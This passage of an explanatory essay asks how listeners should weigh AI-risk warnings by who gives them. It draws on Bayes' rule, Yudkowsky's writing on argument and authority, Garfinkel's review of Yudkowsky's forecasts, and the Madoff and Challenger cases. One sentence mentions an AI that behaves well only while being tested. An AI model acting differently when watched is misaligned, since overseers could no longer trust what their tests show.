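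Even perfect viewing data would not show whether anyone changed their mind. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to these estimates, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A channel's effect depends on both its reach and persuasiveness. A video that convinces 1% of a million viewers changes 10,000 minds, while one that convinces 5% of 100,000 changes 5,000. Chen and Abramovitch have figures for the number of viewers but not the percentage convinced.

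They did hear from a few people who said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos. That is a far more lasting result than an answer on a survey. But viewers who watched such videos and forgot them are much harder to find than those who joined the field.

### One script, several speakers

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to hear the same warning from different speakers, such as Hinton, a company head, Yudkowsky, a little-known engineer and a nurse. Another group would watch something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the risk, say how concerned they were and say whether they supported particular policies. They would answer the same questions again a month later. The researchers could measure action by offering people the chance to write to their representative.

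Who delivers a warning may well make little difference. Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference in effect between a scientist and a news article on AI's environmental harms. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots changed people's beliefs whether or not people knew they were talking to a machine. An experiment comparing speakers should therefore be able to detect a difference as small as d = 0.1. At that size, if one listener were picked at random from each speaker's audience, the better speaker's listener would be the more persuaded about 53% of the time.

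The number of people needed for each speaker is:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

The 1.960 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.1:

n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

A study with five speakers and a group that hears no warning would need about 9,400 people, or 1,570 per group. If 30% failed to return a month later, the researchers would have to start with about 2,240 per group to keep that many. Comparing every speaker with every other would take even more people, because some of the many comparisons would look significant by chance.

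The tests of real communicators used groups of about 50 people. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a larger trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, and planned for 250 people in each main group, enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.25 between any two of those groups. But the trial compares videos about technology's effects on work, so it varies the message and not the speaker.

With a shared script, a company head reading Yudkowsky's words may sound unnatural. The researchers could have other participants hear talks that the speakers wrote themselves. They could use those talks to find out who persuades people best in practice, and keep the shared script to measure how much of the difference comes from the person. To learn whether professors in general persuade better than company heads, they would also need several of each, since one professor may just have a better voice.

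People in a paid experiment also have to sit through a warning that they could click away from at home. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026) argues that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are for a similar reason. After comparing the speakers, researchers could therefore offer the same videos to people online and count how many choose to watch each one.

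The experiment doesn't have to be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people who spent about three minutes reading, or $1.57 each. At three times that price, to allow for a longer talk and more questions, 9,400 people would cost about $44,000, not including the follow-up survey or any speakers' fees. By comparison, 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context.

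## When it is reasonable to judge a warning by its speaker

Experiments on persuasion measure whom people believe, but not whether they are right to. One view is that a sensible listener would ignore the speaker and consider only what was said. Whether a dam is sound depends on its concrete and foundations. Nothing about the engineer who warns of a crack, such as her degree, accent or income, changes either. On this view, a fact that has no effect on whether a claim is true is also no evidence about the claim.

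Something can be evidence of an event without affecting it, so the argument is wrong to move from "has no effect" to "is no evidence". A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but sailors are right to watch it because an approaching storm lowers the pressure. If the engineer inspects the dam every month, a crack makes her more likely to give a warning, so her warning is evidence of a crack. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely her warnings follow the state of the dam, which is a fact about her. The argument does support the narrower claim that if she gives a sound proof that the dam will fail, it stays sound whoever reads it out.

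Philosophers disagree about how much trust a stranger deserves. David Hume argued in 1748 that people have reason to believe testimony only because experience shows that witnesses usually tell the truth. His grounds for suspicion included a witness's doubtful character, interest in the matter, and hesitant or overly vehement delivery. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally believe what others tell them, and that children could learn nothing if they demanded proof of honesty first. On Reid's view, the nurse at the public meeting can believe the researcher until she finds a reason not to, while Hume would want her to know how often people like the researcher have been right.

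### Which traits carry information

Cue validity, as used here, is how much more often a trait goes with true warnings than with false ones (psychologists use the term for several related measures):

cue validity = share of true warnings with the trait ÷ share of false warnings with the trait

If 60% of true warnings about dams and 20% of false ones came from people who had inspected the dam, inspection would have a cue validity of 3. A value of 1 means the trait doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones, and a value below 1 means the trait is evidence against the warning.

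A cue's validity is the rate at which it appears in true warnings divided by the rate at which it appears in false ones. Microphone quality must have a validity very close to 1, even though a tinny recording can make a speaker seem less credible. Knowledge of the system and a record of correct predictions should have validities above 1, though nobody has measured how far above for warnings about AI. The validity of confidence depends on the speaker. If an engineer sounds certain in half of her true warnings and a tenth of her false ones, her certainty has a validity of 5. If her colleague sounds certain every time, his certainty has a validity of 1. Listeners who don't know which kind of speaker they are hearing should assign certainty a value between the two.

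A trait can also stop being a valid sign of reliability once speakers learn that audiences rely on it. Anyone can buy a suit or a better microphone, so people giving false warnings will buy them too, but ten years of published predictions are much harder to fake.

### What a warning does to the odds

The same kind of ratio applies to the warning itself. Before the meeting, the nurse puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks the researcher would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the warning is four times likelier if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells her to multiply the odds by four:

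(1 ÷ 9) × 4 = 4 ÷ 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13 ≈ 31%

Now a campaigner gives the same warning. She thinks he would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because he would probably warn people anyway. That makes it only 1.5 times likelier if the danger is real:

(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5 = 1.5 ÷ 9, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 14%

The campaigner may be completely sincere, but his warning is weak evidence because he would give it in almost any circumstances. For the same reason, his reassurance would be strong evidence. On these figures, he would say the new models looked safe 10% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not, so hearing him say this should lower her estimate to about 3%.

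If a second researcher ran separate tests and reached the same conclusion, the odds would multiply by four again, raising the probability to 64%. But the probability would stay near 31% if the second researcher had only read the first one's paper and trusted it.

Even 14% can be plenty to act on. Imagine that a real flaw would make a dam fail and do $1 billion of damage. An inspection costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of finding the flaw in time for a $50 million repair. When there is a flaw, the inspection saves on average:

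0.8 × ($1,000 million − $50 million) = $760 million

The inspection is worth its price if the chance of a flaw is above 2 ÷ 760, or about 0.3%. A warning from either the researcher or the campaigner is more than enough reason to inspect. Draining the reservoir at once would cost $200 million and make sense only if the chance of a flaw were above 20%, so that decision depends heavily on which of them gave the warning.

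By this reasoning, a large enough harm justifies an inspection at any probability, so anyone could demand one by naming a larger disaster. Part of the answer is that more extreme claims usually deserve a lower starting probability. The resources needed to check a claim also matter, especially for an office that receives thousands of warnings. And AI is harder to inspect than a dam. No test of a new model is known to find 80% of dangerous flaws, and the researcher's main claim is that existing tests prove less than they appear to.

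### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that the speaker should matter much less once the audience has heard the reasons. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then present full and equally good technical cases, and the listener checks the references and finds that they hold up. The geologist should now have at best a small advantage.

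Yudkowsky explains why with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, the truth of a claim produces arguments for it, and the arguments produce expert belief. A listener who has the arguments has already got what the expert's belief was evidence of:

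P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

The equation holds only if the listener can follow the argument. Otherwise, Yudkowsky writes, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and how far to believe them depends heavily on who makes them. He also accepts that authority always matters a little, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a step may take intuitions that come from 30 years of practice. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though he had found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

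The economist Robin Hanson replied that people seldom publish full technical cases for an audience able to follow them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people more often make the opposite mistake of deferring to authority when they could partly evaluate the argument themselves. The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study seem to have made this mistake, since they had the whole finance paper but still judged it far more favorably when it carried a laureate's name.

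A reader who joined the discussion 17 years later argued that the balance had shifted, because popular cranks are good debaters and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. One flaw can invalidate an argument, and a listener who checks only half of it may miss the flaw. Yudkowsky had himself made an exception for global warming, because there is so much evidence that someone who tries to check it all will do worse than someone who tries to work out which authority to trust.

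The engineer at the public meeting can check the argument himself, so he can rely much less on the researcher's authority, though he still has to trust the test records. The nurse cannot check the argument, so the researcher's knowledge and honesty are still evidence of whether the warning is right, even after the talk.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, applied this kind of test to Yudkowsky. Many people interested in AI safety gave Yudkowsky's estimates special weight because he had developed many of the original arguments and had probably thought about them longer than anyone else. That spring Yudkowsky had written a post saying that humanity was almost certain to die. Garfinkel noticed that the post had a large effect although it contained few new arguments, and he took this as a sign that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky himself.

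Garfinkel argued that they should also look at Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been too sure in the 2000s that AI would go very suddenly from modest to overwhelming abilities. He concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

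Some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to the kind of silly essay anyone might have written at school. Garfinkel answered that few people that age start an organisation to prevent the disaster they predict, and that the old forecast closely resembles the present one. A better objection concerns how he chose his examples, which he had called cherry-picked from the start. He later conceded that he should have explained how he found them and that they did not fully support his conclusion. A critic could list five bad misses whether a forecaster was right 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so the list alone doesn't show how reliable the forecaster is.

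Another researcher objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong quality, because people who propose original ideas will make more mistakes than people who never say anything bold. The researcher argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the field had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and estimating probabilities well are different skills. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been early because they were overconfident, and may since have grown attached to it. A community that agrees AI risk is serious still has to know whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 99%.

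Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky's bad miss on nanotechnology is a reason to discount his near-certainty. Garfinkel's critic is also right that the miss has no bearing on the ideas themselves, such as whether an AI could learn to behave well only while people are testing it. A fair record would also include Yudkowsky's successes. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano compared forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, but it is only one question about capabilities, and both men expected the opposite outcome.

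### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Official investigations of disasters sometimes record what officials thought of the person who warned them. Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, 2001 and 2005 that Bernard Madoff's investment business looked fraudulent. His 2005 complaint listed about 30 red flags and called it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff confessed in December 2008. The trustee winding up his firm estimated that investors had lost at least $21.2 billion.

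*Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (Insurance Journal, 2009) quotes e-mails from SEC staff about Markopolos. One staff member had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Another thought he wanted to make money by uncovering the fraud, was "on a fishing expedition", and understood Madoff's operations less well than the SEC did.

David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told senators that enforcement staff had discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty. Kotz thought they had misjudged his motive, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Markopolos had described two possible frauds. He could have earned a bounty for exposing front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders, but not for exposing a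 Ponzi scheme. A man who was after the money would have pressed the front-running charge, but Markopolos called it unlikely.

Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, remembered it differently. She testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that the bounty had made no difference to her and that she had given little thought to Markopolos's motives. She was concerned that he had no personal knowledge of the fraud and was mostly arguing that Madoff's returns were too good to be true. That doubt is more reasonable, because an insider can report what an analyst has to infer. But much of his case rested on the returns and on the volume of trading Madoff would have needed, and other people could check both.

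The staff's one useful fact about Markopolos came from the SEC's Boston office, which had worked with him before and reported that he had very good sources but was too ready to believe them. Some of his tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing. Suh said this gave Markopolos more credibility, but that the team "really didn't give much thought or time to his track record". The Boston office, which knew him best, was impressed by the complaint and wanted an investigation.

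Staff were also judging Madoff, who had a far better reputation. Kotz found that they trusted him too much. Madoff sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped names, and told them he was on the shortlist to be the SEC's next chairman. His standing was real evidence that he was successful, but much weaker evidence that he was honest, because a large fraud depends on people trusting the person who runs it.

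None of this should have decided the matter, because the SEC could easily have checked the trades. Consultants to the inspector general said that the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trades with an independent third party. Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC never did so in two investigations and three examinations. Examiners drafted a letter asking for trading data but did not send it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. Madoff was not making the trades, so the reply would have contained very little data.

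The SEC branch chief, Meaghan Cheung, disputed this account. *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, argues that her team took the complaint seriously and began work at once. It says that colleagues who had recently examined Madoff's firm assured the team that it did execute trades, in Europe, and that Madoff's largest client vouched for him. It also argues that the team had few staff and that critics were judging it with hindsight.

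Her lawyers have a point that the red flags look more obvious after a confession, though Kotz found that several private firms had seen the same signs beforehand and decided not to invest. Their argument is weaker for the missing check, because it was clear even without hindsight that a person suspected of inventing trades should not be the one who confirms them.

### The night before the Challenger launch

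On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of *Challenger*. They told NASA that cold might prevent the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. Doubts about the speakers can't explain why officials overrode them. Their warning had about as much cue validity as a warning can have, because Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues were experts on those joints and had nothing to gain from a delay, while their employer had a customer to please.

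According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged the data and asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its advice over the engineers' objections, and the officials who gave final approval never learned of those objections. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

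A better argument was available that night. Discussion had centred on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in warm weather as well as cold. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is:

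35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and 35 to choose four from the seven damaged ones. The commission knew which launch had failed when it divided the flights this way, so the figure somewhat overstates the evidence. But the engineers had already named temperature as the cause. If the engineers had also shown the undamaged flights, NASA's officials could have relied less on Boisjoly's intuition, which they could neither check nor quantify.

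### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy tried to work out how officials could recognise a true warning in time. They use the name "Cassandra" for someone who was right but ignored, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They studied past cases, including those of Markopolos, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and then examined current warnings. Their chapter on AI centres on Yudkowsky.

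Their criteria fall into four groups. For the warning, they ask whether such a disaster has happened before, whether it sounds outlandish, and whether anyone could do something about it. Decision-makers are more likely to ignore a warning if nobody is clearly responsible for the problem or if it is too complex for them. Critics may reject it because they have a professional stake in the accepted view. The person giving the warning is typically a proven technical expert who reasons from data, questions conventional opinion, feels personally responsible, and often has an off-putting manner. Markopolos fits the last description, at least after the event. The Washington Times (2009) reports that he told Congress the SEC's entire staff could spend a day in a baseball stadium and fail to find first base.

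Among these criteria, expertise and reliance on data plausibly make a warning more likely to be true. An outlandish subject, a confused bureaucracy and a rude expert help explain why people ignored a warning, but they would explain this equally well if the warning were false. Yudkowsky's warning about AI meets many of the criteria that explain neglect, and a reader who adds up all the criteria could mistake the reasons people ignore a warning for evidence of danger.

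Meredith Whitney, one of the book's own Cassandras, is an example of how little the criteria protect against false warnings. A bank analyst, she became famous in 2007 for warning that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend, which it soon did. In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there was "not a doubt in my mind" that a wave of American cities and counties would default on their bonds. She expected 50 to 100 sizeable defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, within about a year. Nothing close to that happened. She was still a data-driven expert, as confident as before and with a better record, but she was now forecasting the finances of local governments instead of banks.

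### Counting the warners who were wrong

Studying only ignored people who turned out to be right can make a useless trait look like a sign of truth. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. Abrasive people give 60% of the true warnings and 60% of the false ones, so abrasiveness has a cue validity of 1. Officials ignore 80% of abrasive people and 40% of polite ones, whatever they say. These are the warnings they ignore:

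| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| From abrasive people | 24 | 456 |
| From polite people | 8 | 152 |

Three-quarters of the 32 people whom officials wrongly ignored were abrasive, but so were three-quarters of the people they rightly ignored. Of the ignored warnings, 5% were true whether or not the speaker was abrasive. An author who wrote only about the 32 would miss this and might advise officials to listen harder to abrasive people.

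Warnings that people heed can also go uncredited. Programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. If a government stopped a dangerous AI project in time, the people who had called for it might seem to have been wrong.

The remedy is to record every warning when it arrives and later check whether each one was right. Kotz's office was considering a system like this for the SEC. It would log the source of each tip, why staff did or did not act on it, and who decided. After a few years, the SEC could count how often outsiders, bounty-seekers and people with a mixed history had been right, instead of having to rely on an investigator's doubts about them.
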